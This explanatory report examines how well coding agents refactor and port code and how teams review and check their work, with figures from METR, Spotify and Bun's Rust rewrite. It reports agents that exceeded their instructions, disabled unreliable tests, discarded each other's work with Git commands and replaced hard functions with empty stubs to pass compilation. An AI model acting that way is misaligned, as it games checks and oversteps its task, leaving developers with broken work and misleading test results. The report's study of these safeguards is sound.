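In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how four maintainers had judged 296 agent-written fixes for real problems in three Python projects. Maintainers look after open-source projects and decide which changes to merge. Most of the fixes had passed an automatic grader. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written a change.

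To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

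This gap doesn't measure bad design. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was too long or didn't follow the project's standards, but others because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, which leaves little room for design decisions. A 2,600-line refactoring leaves much more, but METR did not test any. The study does show that people who know a project find serious faults in code that has passed its tests. The 68% also shows that they sometimes disagree with their own project's past decisions.

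METR lists several reasons not to take the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR found improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

The lack of feedback is a weaker objection when the agent works overnight, because nobody who knows the intended design is awake to correct it. The agent can still revise its work repeatedly in response to the tests. In the morning the developer has the result of one attempt and can send it back for another.

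### Agents' refactorings in Java projects

Benchmarks can't show what developers use agents for. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,998 commits by agents in 1,613 Java projects, in which a detection tool found 51,412 refactorings. It also compared the code before and after each of the 3,907 commits whose messages mentioned a refactoring.

The structural gains were small. Refactorings that changed both the inside of a method and the way other code calls it, such as splitting one method into two, shortened the class by a median of about 15 lines. Renaming variables, the most common refactoring, had almost no effect on these measurements, though it may well have made the code easier to read. The researchers also counted design smells, which are structural warning signs such as circular dependencies between parts of a program. A few commits removed many of them,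 but most made no real difference, and the median change was zero.

People don't reliably refactor better than agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a code smell and more than 30% introduced a new one. Their own data come mostly from OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 94% of the pull requests. Claude Code wrote 0.2%, so the study offers little evidence about it.

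Agents rarely set out to fix larger design problems. Duplication was the main reason for 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% in an older survey of developers at Microsoft. The two figures come from very different methods, and developers may give agents the routine work and do the rest themselves. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that developers identify which parts of a program need restructuring and have agents restructure them, which also fits the CodeTaste results.

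### Code that gets worse with every change

An agent that works on the same service every night has to build on its own earlier decisions. Orlanski and colleagues set up 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, a code search tool starts with Python files, then has to support two more languages, then structural patterns, and so on. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. It may choose any internal structure for the code.

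The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few difficult functions. They calculate it from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code and rises with every condition and loop:

mass of a function = complexity × √(number of lines)

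erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

For example, a function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Ten functions, each with a complexity of 2 and nine lines, have a mass of 2 × 3 = 6 each, or 60 together. A program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 120 ÷ 180, or 67%.

The agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the repositories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. To handle seven command options, the model wrote seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one function.

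The comparison with human code is rough, because one of these stages and one step in a repository's history are not equal amounts of work, and the agents were told only to solve the problem, not to keep the code tidy. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most of the models tested, the code started out better with such prompts but still got worse at each stage.

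Newer models have improved in some respects. In one run on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the live leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had a verbosity of 16%, below the 19% average of the human repositories, but its erosion was still 56%. Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 70% at medium effort and 50% at the highest listed effort, which cost about four times as much. The best share of stages passed in full has risen only slightly, from 14.8% in the paper to 16.3%.

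High erosion is a reason to look at a program more closely, but low erosion doesn't show that the design is right. The repaired billing helper has a complexity of about 5, well below the limit of 10, so it adds nothing to erosion. Merging the helpers also removed some duplicated lines. By both measures, the billing service has stayed the same or improved.

### Can the team fix the design later?

Bad structure rarely causes harm right away, which is a fair argument for letting agents work alone. The repository keeps the old version, and if an agent can restructure code for a few dollars, the team can have it redone when the need becomes clear. Programmers often sensibly put off design decisions until they know more. In the billing service, separating the two helpers again would take a few minutes.

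But somebody has to notice the problem before it causes harm. The colleague who wanted more attempts for lookups had no reason to think about customers at the checkout. Agents also have to work with the structure they leave behind. In Orlanski and colleagues' study, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, though partly because the programs had grown. Thillen and colleagues mention autonomous agents that built a web browser from scratch. The agents progressed quickly at first, but then could no longer extend their own code.

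### An overnight order to "clean up this service"

This order is even vaguer than those in CodeTaste, which at least named an area. If the developer gives it to an agent in the evening, the agent will most likely make a modest change that corrects names, removes some unused code and passes all the tests. That change may be worth having, but it probably won't include the restructuring that the service needed most. It might also include a merged retry helper, and the test results would look the same in each case.

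Encouraging the agent to be more ambitious doesn't solve this. When GPT-5.2 planned first in CodeTaste, it changed more than twice as many lines as without a plan, but only 15% of them matched the patterns of the human refactoring. With detailed instructions, 48% matched, the same share as for the human developers' own changes. A bigger overnight change therefore gives the team more to read and isn't necessarily closer to what they wanted.

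It would be better to spend the first night on proposals. The agent reads the service and lists several possible refactorings, without editing anything. For each one, it states which functions would share code afterwards and which later changes would become easier or riskier. In the morning, someone who knows the service picks one and writes down the details. For the retry helpers, the order for the second night might read:

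> Move the loop in both retry helpers into one shared function. Charges and lookups must each keep their own list of retryable errors and number of attempts. Never retry a charge after a lost reply, because the provider can't recognise duplicates. Update every call and delete the old loops. If you find any other difference between the helpers, leave both alone and report it.

The last sentence covers differences that the developer has forgotten or never knew about. It helps only if the agent notices them, but it gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without merging anything.

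Writing such an instruction takes time, and the developer could change two short functions almost as quickly by hand. It is worth the time when the same decision applies to dozens of files. A single sentence is enough when the instruction has only one sensible reading, as with the type declarations in gqlgen.

Recurring tasks need particular care. A developer who schedules a monthly cleanup writes the instruction once, for code that mostly doesn't exist yet, so they can't say which functions should stay separate. That doesn't matter if the agent is only removing unused imports. But an instruction to improve the structure every month would let the agent make new design decisions each time, building on those it made the month before.

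## Review of the finished pull request

If the merged retry helper gets past the permissions, approval prompts and tests, the reviewer is the last person who can stop it before the pull request is merged. Catching bad design depends most on the reviewer, because tests don't detect it. The review works only if someone reads the change, the diff contains what they need to judge it, and they are free to reject it.

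People can find faults by reviewing a finished pull request. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests, although they were reading short changes for a study.

### Does anybody read the change?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

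Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times in number, while its reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The number with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, because the total had tripled.

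The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a pull request without comment read it carefully or just clicked. But the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. The extra pull requests were probably not all flawless.

Reviewers at this company did not neglect AI-written changes more than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as those without it, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. The main problem seems to have been the volume of changes.

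*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents came into use, so agents explain only part of the low rate. A developer with several background agents running overnight probably has more in common with this group than with the average contributor.

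### Six and a half hours of reading

The human refactorings in CodeTaste averaged 2,605 edited lines. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one of them takes

2,605 ÷ 400 ≈ 6.5 hours

The reading rate is an assumption. At 200 lines an hour the review would take 13 hours, and at 800 a little over three.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, so a refactoring of this size could take up most of that time. By contrast, the median pull request at He and colleagues' company had 61 changed lines by April 2026, which takes about nine minutes to review at the same rate.

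Reviewers say they often can't give large changes the time they need. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% reported that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Of those who could compare, 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. In addition, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

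Most agents' pull requests aren't very large. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects, and found no significant overall difference in the number of changed lines. Claude Code's pull requests were larger than the human ones, and GitHub Copilot's were smaller. A refactoring can easily be an exception, because one sentence from the developer may lead to edits in dozens of files.

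### Why a refactoring is hard to read

When an agent moves a function to another file, a plain diff shows deleted lines in one file and added lines in the other, so the moved code looks new. The reviewer has to compare the two versions word by word or trust that the agent didn't change the function while moving it.

Renaming causes a different problem. Suppose that the billing agent renames `client` to `provider` throughout the service, which changes 300 lines. One of them looks like this:

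```diff
- result = client.send(charge, retry_on=ConnectionRefused)
+ result = provider.send(charge, retry_on=ProviderError)
```

The second change on this line makes the service repeat a charge after any error. The reviewer has just read 200 pairs of lines that differed only in the name, and this pair looks much the same. The change would stand out if the rest of the file were untouched.

A diff also leaves out the designs the agent rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. Reviewers have traditionally got these from the author, but a developer who left the agent to work overnight may not know them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described asking an author about a choice and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". The developer can ask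 the agent afterwards, but its answer is no more reliable than the one Crane got about his deleted database.

### What changes between submission and merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made using Claude Code with 567 made by people. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the people's. Among the merged pull requests, 45.1% of the agent's and 41.5% of the people's received further commits before merging, a difference that could be due to chance.

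Among the 214 agent pull requests with such revisions, 47.7% needed a bug fix and 27.1% needed refactoring, or about 21% and 12% of all the agent's merged pull requests. The bug fixes often concerned error handling, where the agent's code had not distinguished recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones, and the merged retry helper has much the same fault.

These figures suggest that a second look is worthwhile, but they don't measure how much reviewers catch. Some of the further commits made after a pull request was opened may fix problems that the author found without a reviewer. Claude was also a co-author in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. The median time from opening to merging was only 1.23 hours, so reviewers of half the merged changes had at most that long to read them.

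Rejections are harder to learn from because they often come without a reason. For *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of cases, nobody had given a reason. Eight pull requests were rejected for being too large. Agents wrote all eight, and Claude Code wrote seven of them.

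Reviewers cited poor design for six of the 109 human pull requests, but for only five of the 545 by agents. This might mean that agents design well, or that developers give them tasks that involve little design. Reviewers may also have closed badly designed changes without saying why. They stated too few reasons for the study to show which explanation is right.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the outcome of a pull request from what is known when it is opened, such as its size, its description and the project's popularity. Their best models scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. This is less impressive than it looks, because if projects accept 80% of pull requests, a model that always predicts acceptance scores 0.89. The clarity of the text was among the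 most useful predictors, perhaps because reviewers judge a change by its description, or perhaps because good descriptions accompany good code.

The models were much worse at predicting the number of comments and the time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues point out that a small change can take a long time if it raises a question of design, so a team can't estimate review time from the size of a change alone. The merged retry helper is about eight lines long, but a reviewer has to talk to someone who knows the payment provider to judge it.

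### Is the reviewer free to reject it?

Open-source maintainers reject many changes, and they have little reason to accept a stranger's change out of politeness. In the collection that Nakashima and colleagues used, the share of pull requests closed without a merge ranged from 14% for OpenAI's Codex to 45% for GitHub Copilot, compared with 17% for people. Their submitters withdrew some of these pull requests.

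Inside a company, the author of a pull request is usually a colleague waiting for the review. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week. In the survey, pressure to review faster had become more frequent for 42% of respondents and less frequent for 13%. At the company with the target, management counted merged pull requests, so each rejection lowered a colleague's figure. The share that merged still fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. This gives no sign that people had stopped rejecting changes.

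Rejecting a large refactoring also takes much more work than approving it, which takes one click. Because the tests pass, a reviewer who wants to reject the change has to understand it well enough to explain what is wrong with it.

Agents make rejection easier in other ways. Nobody has spent a week writing the code, and another attempt may cost only a few dollars, so a reviewer may hesitate less to tell a colleague to start again. Newman and colleagues also found that 31% of respondents thought authors now took comments less personally, while 12% disagreed.

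### Reverts and later bugs

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. If reviewers were letting through many more serious faults, teams should have had to undo more merges. Like He and colleagues, this report therefore treats the result as good evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

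The revert rate is weak evidence about design, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and decides that reverting is the easiest remedy. If the billing team discovered the double charges, it would probably add the missing condition to the merged helper and keep the rest. In the case of the repaired helper from the previous section, the team would revert the colleague's later change to the number of attempts, so the revert figures would not include the decision to merge the helpers.

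He and colleagues found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Over the whole period, though, bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests overall, so their share fell.

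Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked directly for later bugs. They searched for commits whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "bug", and traced the lines those commits changed back to the pull request that had last edited them. They divided each project's use of agents into four periods. In all four, agents' merged pull requests were the source of a bug less often than people's, but the difference was statistically significant in only one period and negligible in size.

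This supports letting agents work alone as long as review continues, since both groups had been accepted for merging. However, the method may miss faults like the one in the billing example, because a repair that only adds a missing condition changes no existing line that could be traced back. The study also covers only Python projects, with data up to November 2025.

### Making a refactoring reviewable

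The most useful step is to keep different kinds of edit apart. Agents tend not to do this by themselves. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 39.9% of Claude Code's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. The billing developer could ask for three pull requests in place of one:

1. Rename `client` to `provider` and change nothing else. The reviewer can apply the same rename to the old code with an ordinary programming tool and compare the results. If they are identical, nobody has to read the 300 lines.
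2. Move the two retry helpers into one file without editing them. Git can display moved lines in a separate colour, so a line that changed on the way stands out.
3. Merge the helpers. This diff is perhaps 30 lines long, and the reviewer can give it their full attention.

The order matters because Git detects a moved line only if its text is unchanged. If the agent renames and moves code in one commit, many of the moved lines look new. Specialised programs, like the one Horikawa and colleagues used to count refactorings, can detect some combined changes, but separate commits are simpler to check.

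Splitting a change doesn't by itself shorten the reading. Twenty pull requests of 130 lines still take six and a half hours if somebody has to read every line. The team saves time on the lines that a tool can verify, and if the reviewer rejects the first pull request because the direction is wrong, nobody has to read the other nineteen. But every part has to work on its own, and a reviewer who sees only the seventh may not recognise where the design is heading.

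Reviewers also need to know why a design is a good one, and agents' long descriptions often don't explain this, even if they describe every edit accurately. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code's pull requests and 56 for people's. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and 20% said more often. But 42% said they more often spent extra time on poorly explained pull requests, and 25% said less often.

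When an agent merges two functions, it would help more if it listed each difference between them and explained what happened to it. For the billing service, one entry might read:

> The old charge helper retried only after a refused connection, but the new one retries after any error. I found no reason in the code or its history for the difference.

A reviewer who reads this knows which question to ask. The list is only as accurate as the agent's comparison of the two old helpers, but the helpers are short enough for the reviewer to check it.

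Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures had helped most. Self-review before submission (27%) and more information about the author's intent (26%) were the top choices, while only 11% chose blocking oversized pull requests. These are opinions, and nobody measured how many faults each measure prevented.

### Reviewing the plan or the diff

A reviewer can read a 300-word plan in a couple of minutes, while reading the diff of a large refactoring takes hours. But reviewers find different problems in the plan than in the diff.

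| Problem | In the plan | In the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Charges and lookups should stay separate | Easy to spot if the plan names both helpers | Visible, but surrounded by other edits |
| The new helper lacks a condition | Visible only if the plan lists the differences | Visible in the deleted lines |
| The agent departed from the plan | Not visible | Visible to a reader who knows the plan |
| The agent left an old copy in place | Not visible | Easy to miss, because a diff mostly omits unchanged code |

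It therefore makes sense to settle the design of a large refactoring before the agent writes the code, and then use the diff to check that the agent followed it. Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that developers are moving away from this practice. More respondents agreed than disagreed that pull request authors now discuss design with them less before submitting, and interviewees explained that AI makes it quick to try a design out in code.

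In an interview, one engineering manager said he asks his team to write down the design and the reasons for it, and to keep this document with the change so the reviewer can compare the two. It also matters who reads the plan. In Jules, the developer who asked for the refactoring usually approves it, and that person already thinks the duplication should go. The payments group is more likely to object, but if it sees only the pull request, it can't do so until the code is finished.

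### Approving because everything passed

Suppose a colleague opens the pull request with the merged helper. All tests have passed, a second model has reviewed the code and found no problems, and the colleague approves it without reading the diff.

Spending little time on review can be reasonable. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a Codex pull request that adjusted a test configuration. The project merged it within about a day, after all 14 automatic checks passed, with no recorded discussion by human reviewers. If such a change is wrong, the team will probably notice quickly and can undo it easily.

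But the colleague's approval adds no safety, because it would have been the same whatever the diff contained. People who argue for unattended work count tests and human review as separate safeguards, but here the review only repeats the test result. By the earlier estimate from Dristi and Dwyer's study, about 7 in 100 refactorings that pass their tests are faulty. A reviewer who catches half of these leaves three or four, while one who approves everything that passes leaves all seven, each with a human approval recorded in the repository.

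That record can mislead people later. A programmer who notices that charges repeat after any error may see the approval and assume that someone on the team intended the behavior.

In the part of the survey about AI tools, 46% of respondents said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI comments.

Teams can be more honest about what a person has checked. They could let low-risk changes merge automatically under a written rule, without human approval. For other changes, the reviewer could state what they did and didn't check, for example "I compared both old retry helpers with the new one, but didn't read the renames". In the billing service, that comparison would take a few minutes. The reviewer would find a condition in the old charge helper that the new one lacks, and could ask the payments group about it before the merge.

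## Automatic checks in place of a person watching

A reviewer who approves whatever has passed the tests adds no safety, so a team might as well spend that time improving the tests. This is the best argument for unattended refactoring, because it holds even if agents make as many mistakes as people do. Human review is unreliable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and almost a third of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied received no human review. Telling people to concentrate harder probably won't change either result.

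Watching an agent protects only the run being watched, while an automatic check works the same way on every change. If a fault gets through, the team can write a test for it, and that test applies to every later change, whoever makes it.

### Spotify's background agent

Spotify automated much of its code maintenance before it had coding agents. Its Fleet Management system runs small scripts over thousands of repositories and opens a pull request in each. Since mid-2024, about half of the company's pull requests have come from this system. But a script has to handle every variation in the code, and the one that updates Java libraries grew to over 20,000 lines. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes how the company replaced such scripts with prompts to a coding agent, nicknamed Honk, and kept the rest of the system.

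By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. Some replaced an old way of writing Java data types with a newer one. Others moved data pipelines to a new version of a library, switched to new interface components or edited configuration files. Spotify estimates that the agent saved 60–90% of the time needed to write the changes by hand, but doesn't explain how it measured the saving.

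The later parts of the series share a title. The third, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, lists the failures that worry the company:

- The agent produces no pull request, which is a minor annoyance.
- The pull request fails in CI, and an engineer has to decide whether to repair half-finished work.
- The pull request passes in CI but is wrong. Spotify considers this the most serious failure, because such faults are hard to spot when a change covers thousands of components.

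The agent therefore has to pass two sets of checks before a pull request opens. The first consists of verifiers, small programs that format, build and test the code. The contents of the repository determine which verifiers activate. For example, a pom.xml file activates the one for Maven, a Java build tool. The agent sees only one "verify" tool, which returns a short list of the relevant errors. It can use this tool at any time, and the system runs all the verifiers again at the end.

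The second check is a model that Spotify calls the judge. It receives the original request and the diff and decides whether they match. The company added it because some agents did work that nobody had asked for, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests.

The judge rejects about a quarter of the agent's sessions, and the agent then corrects its work in half of these. The most common reason for a rejection is that the agent went beyond its instructions.

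These figures show how often the judge rejects a change, but not how often it is right. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published them, so some of the rejected changes may have been good, and an unknown number of bad ones passed. In the part of *Background Coding Agents* (2025) about prompts, Spotify admits to "flying mostly by intuition" and asks how it would know whether a merged change had solved the original problem.

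The judge is useful because the request can contain information that the code lacks. If the request said only to remove the duplication in the billing service's retry code, the judge would probably accept the merged helper. If it also said never to repeat a charge after a lost reply, the judge could detect that the new code repeats one.

### A migration without tests

Part four of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* shows what happens when the tests are missing. Spotify wanted to retire two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. The pipelines used three frameworks, and in one of them the code varied so much between teams that nobody could write a prompt to cover it, so the company left those pipelines out.

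In the other two frameworks, repositories rarely had tests the agent could run, so the teams that owned the pipelines had to test the changes by hand before merging. The agent also often guessed wrong about which new data field matched an old one, until the engineers gave it tables of the exact matches. Where a field required judgement, they told it to leave the code unchanged and add a comment linking to the guide for human engineers.

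The team rolled out 240 pull requests this way. Spotify estimates that this saved ten engineering weeks. The real saving was probably smaller, because ten weeks is also Spotify's estimate for doing the whole migration by hand, including the framework it dropped.

Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a much larger number, over 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of them merged with no human involved. That total covers several years of Fleet Management and includes pull requests from ordinary scripts, so it is of little use for judging Honk. Checking a script also checks much of its output, because the script makes the same edit everywhere, whereas an agent decides anew in each repository. Spotify also found that agents do measurably worse in the parts of its code where teams follow different patterns.

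### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. Claude Code runs on it, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Forgetting to release memory causes leaks, and releasing it twice can cause a crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code that contains many of these mistakes.

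In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate Bun from Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The port was merged 11 days after it started. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The copies ran in about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. The model was a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

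Porting code to another language differs from refactoring, but both have to preserve behaviour. Sumner asked for Rust code that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig code, with the same architecture, and left improvements for later. The port is therefore a good test of whether checks can protect behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how well agents can design software.

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer would need about 2,500 hours to read it, which is more than a year of full-time work. Several things took the place of that reading:

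1. **Written rules.** Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He read the results and tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. **Two reviewers per change.** These were further copies of Claude that did not see the first one's reasoning and had instructions to find reasons why the code was wrong. Another copy applied the corrections.
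3. **The compiler.** It reported about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' list of tasks.
4. **The test suite.** The tests are in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked for himself that the tests were really running. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked whether the reviewing agents caught the differences.

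Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, so the work was not quite unattended. But he supervised the process rather than the individual steps, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents worked through the compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

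### What the checks on Bun missed

The early failures did little harm because no customer was using the new code. Two minutes into the first full run, agents that shared a folder began running Git commands that hid or discarded each other's work. Sumner used the prompt to ban these commands and later divided the agents among four working copies. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

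By July he knew of 19 regressions (things the port had broken), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's `assert` in Zig runs the code inside its brackets in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in the debug version. One `debug_assert!` contained a step needed to reload edited files, so reloading worked in the debug version but sometimes broke in the release version that users received.

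Someone who didn't know Rust could have spotted another regression. An agent had written 64 where the original had a limit of up to 2,048, and had labelled the number a placeholder in a comment. The placeholder was still there after the reviews and tests. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program on his own computer. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) listed at least eight fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. One regression had caused network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to give up too early. Version 1.4 also added many new features, and the notes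 don't identify which faults came from the port, so 19 is a minimum.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough. He calls the million new lines "unreviewed", which ignores Sumner's reading and the reviewing agents. But he is right about the tests, because passing them doesn't show whether the code works in cases they don't cover.

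One good reply is that a port only has to behave as well as the old version, so a bug that it copies is not a new fault. Another is that Rust's compiler covers many of the memory errors that the tests had let through. Sumner says version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig version. However, the compiler doesn't fully check code marked `unsafe`, and Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such marks a week after the merge. Kelley and Sumner both have an interest in the outcome.

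One fix from the week of the merge closely resembles the billing example. According to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of the project's changes, Bun stopped automatically resending requests after a server drops the connection if they are unsafe to repeat, such as a card charge. It's unclear from the digest whether the Zig version had the same fault, but either way the tests apparently hadn't caught it.

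### Checks during the release

A team can also check a new version while customers use the service. A cautious team first compares it with the old version, then gives it to a few customers, and has a program switch back to the old version if something goes wrong.

To compare the old and new versions, the team sends each customer request to both. Customers receive only the old version's answer, while a program records any differences. Unlike generated inputs, these requests have the mix and oddities of real use. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, made a simpler comparison by running the same script on the old and new versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new one's stayed below about 118 MiB for all 4,096. Comparing only the answers would not have shown this difference.

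In the billing service, the new version needs a stand-in for the payment provider during the comparison, or customers would pay twice. The comparison will find nothing wrong with the merged helper if the stand-in accepts every charge. If the stand-in instead replays what the real provider did, including the 50 or so lost replies a day, the merged helper makes second attempts that the old one never made, and the comparison would flag them on the first day.

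Next, the team releases the new version to perhaps 1% of customers and raises the share in stages. This reveals crashes, slow responses and combinations that nobody simulated, and it limits the damage. One per cent of 50,000 charges is 500 a day, so the merged helper would double-charge one customer every two days instead of 50 a day. But rare faults are also harder to notice at this stage. The chance that even one lost reply occurs on the first day is

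1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

During this stage, a program compares the two versions on measures such as error rate and response time. If the new version is worse by more than a set margin, the program sends all customers back to the old one. This can take seconds, far less than a person would need. Switching back works only if the old version can still run, but it may not if the new one has changed the database tables.

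This safeguard would make the merged helper look like an improvement. The helper repeats charges that the old one reported as problems, and most of the repeats succeed, so the error rate falls. To detect the fault, the team would have to compare the number of charges the provider received with the number of orders.

| Check | Reveals | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions on the same traffic | Different answers to real requests | Effects on outside systems that the stand-in doesn't reproduce |
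| Release to a small share of users | Crashes, delays and errors in real use | Rare faults, and faults that look like success |
| Automatic return to the old version | Nothing new, but it quickly ends a fault that the measurements show | Faults that no measurement shows, and harm already done |

The repaired helper from the design section would pass all of these checks, because it behaves exactly like the two old ones until somebody edits it.

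### When two checks miss the same faults

Suppose the tests miss 10% of faulty changes, and a reviewing model also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if the two checks fail independently. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the tests × share of those that the reviewer also misses

If the tests and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of faults get past both. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of the faults that the tests miss, 6% of all faults get past both. If it misses all of them, the figure is 10%, the same as with the tests alone.

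*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are close to the last case when the reviewer has only the code to go by, because they learned from the same data and so probably have the same blind spots. It adds that without a separate description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. The argument is a hypothesis, but other studies partly support it.

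*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. A reviewer model from another company should therefore help, but perhaps less as models improve. Multiple-choice questions are far from code review, though. *Coding Triangle* (2025), which is closer to it but tested models that are now old, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to judge its own programming solutions correct than those of QwQ-32B.

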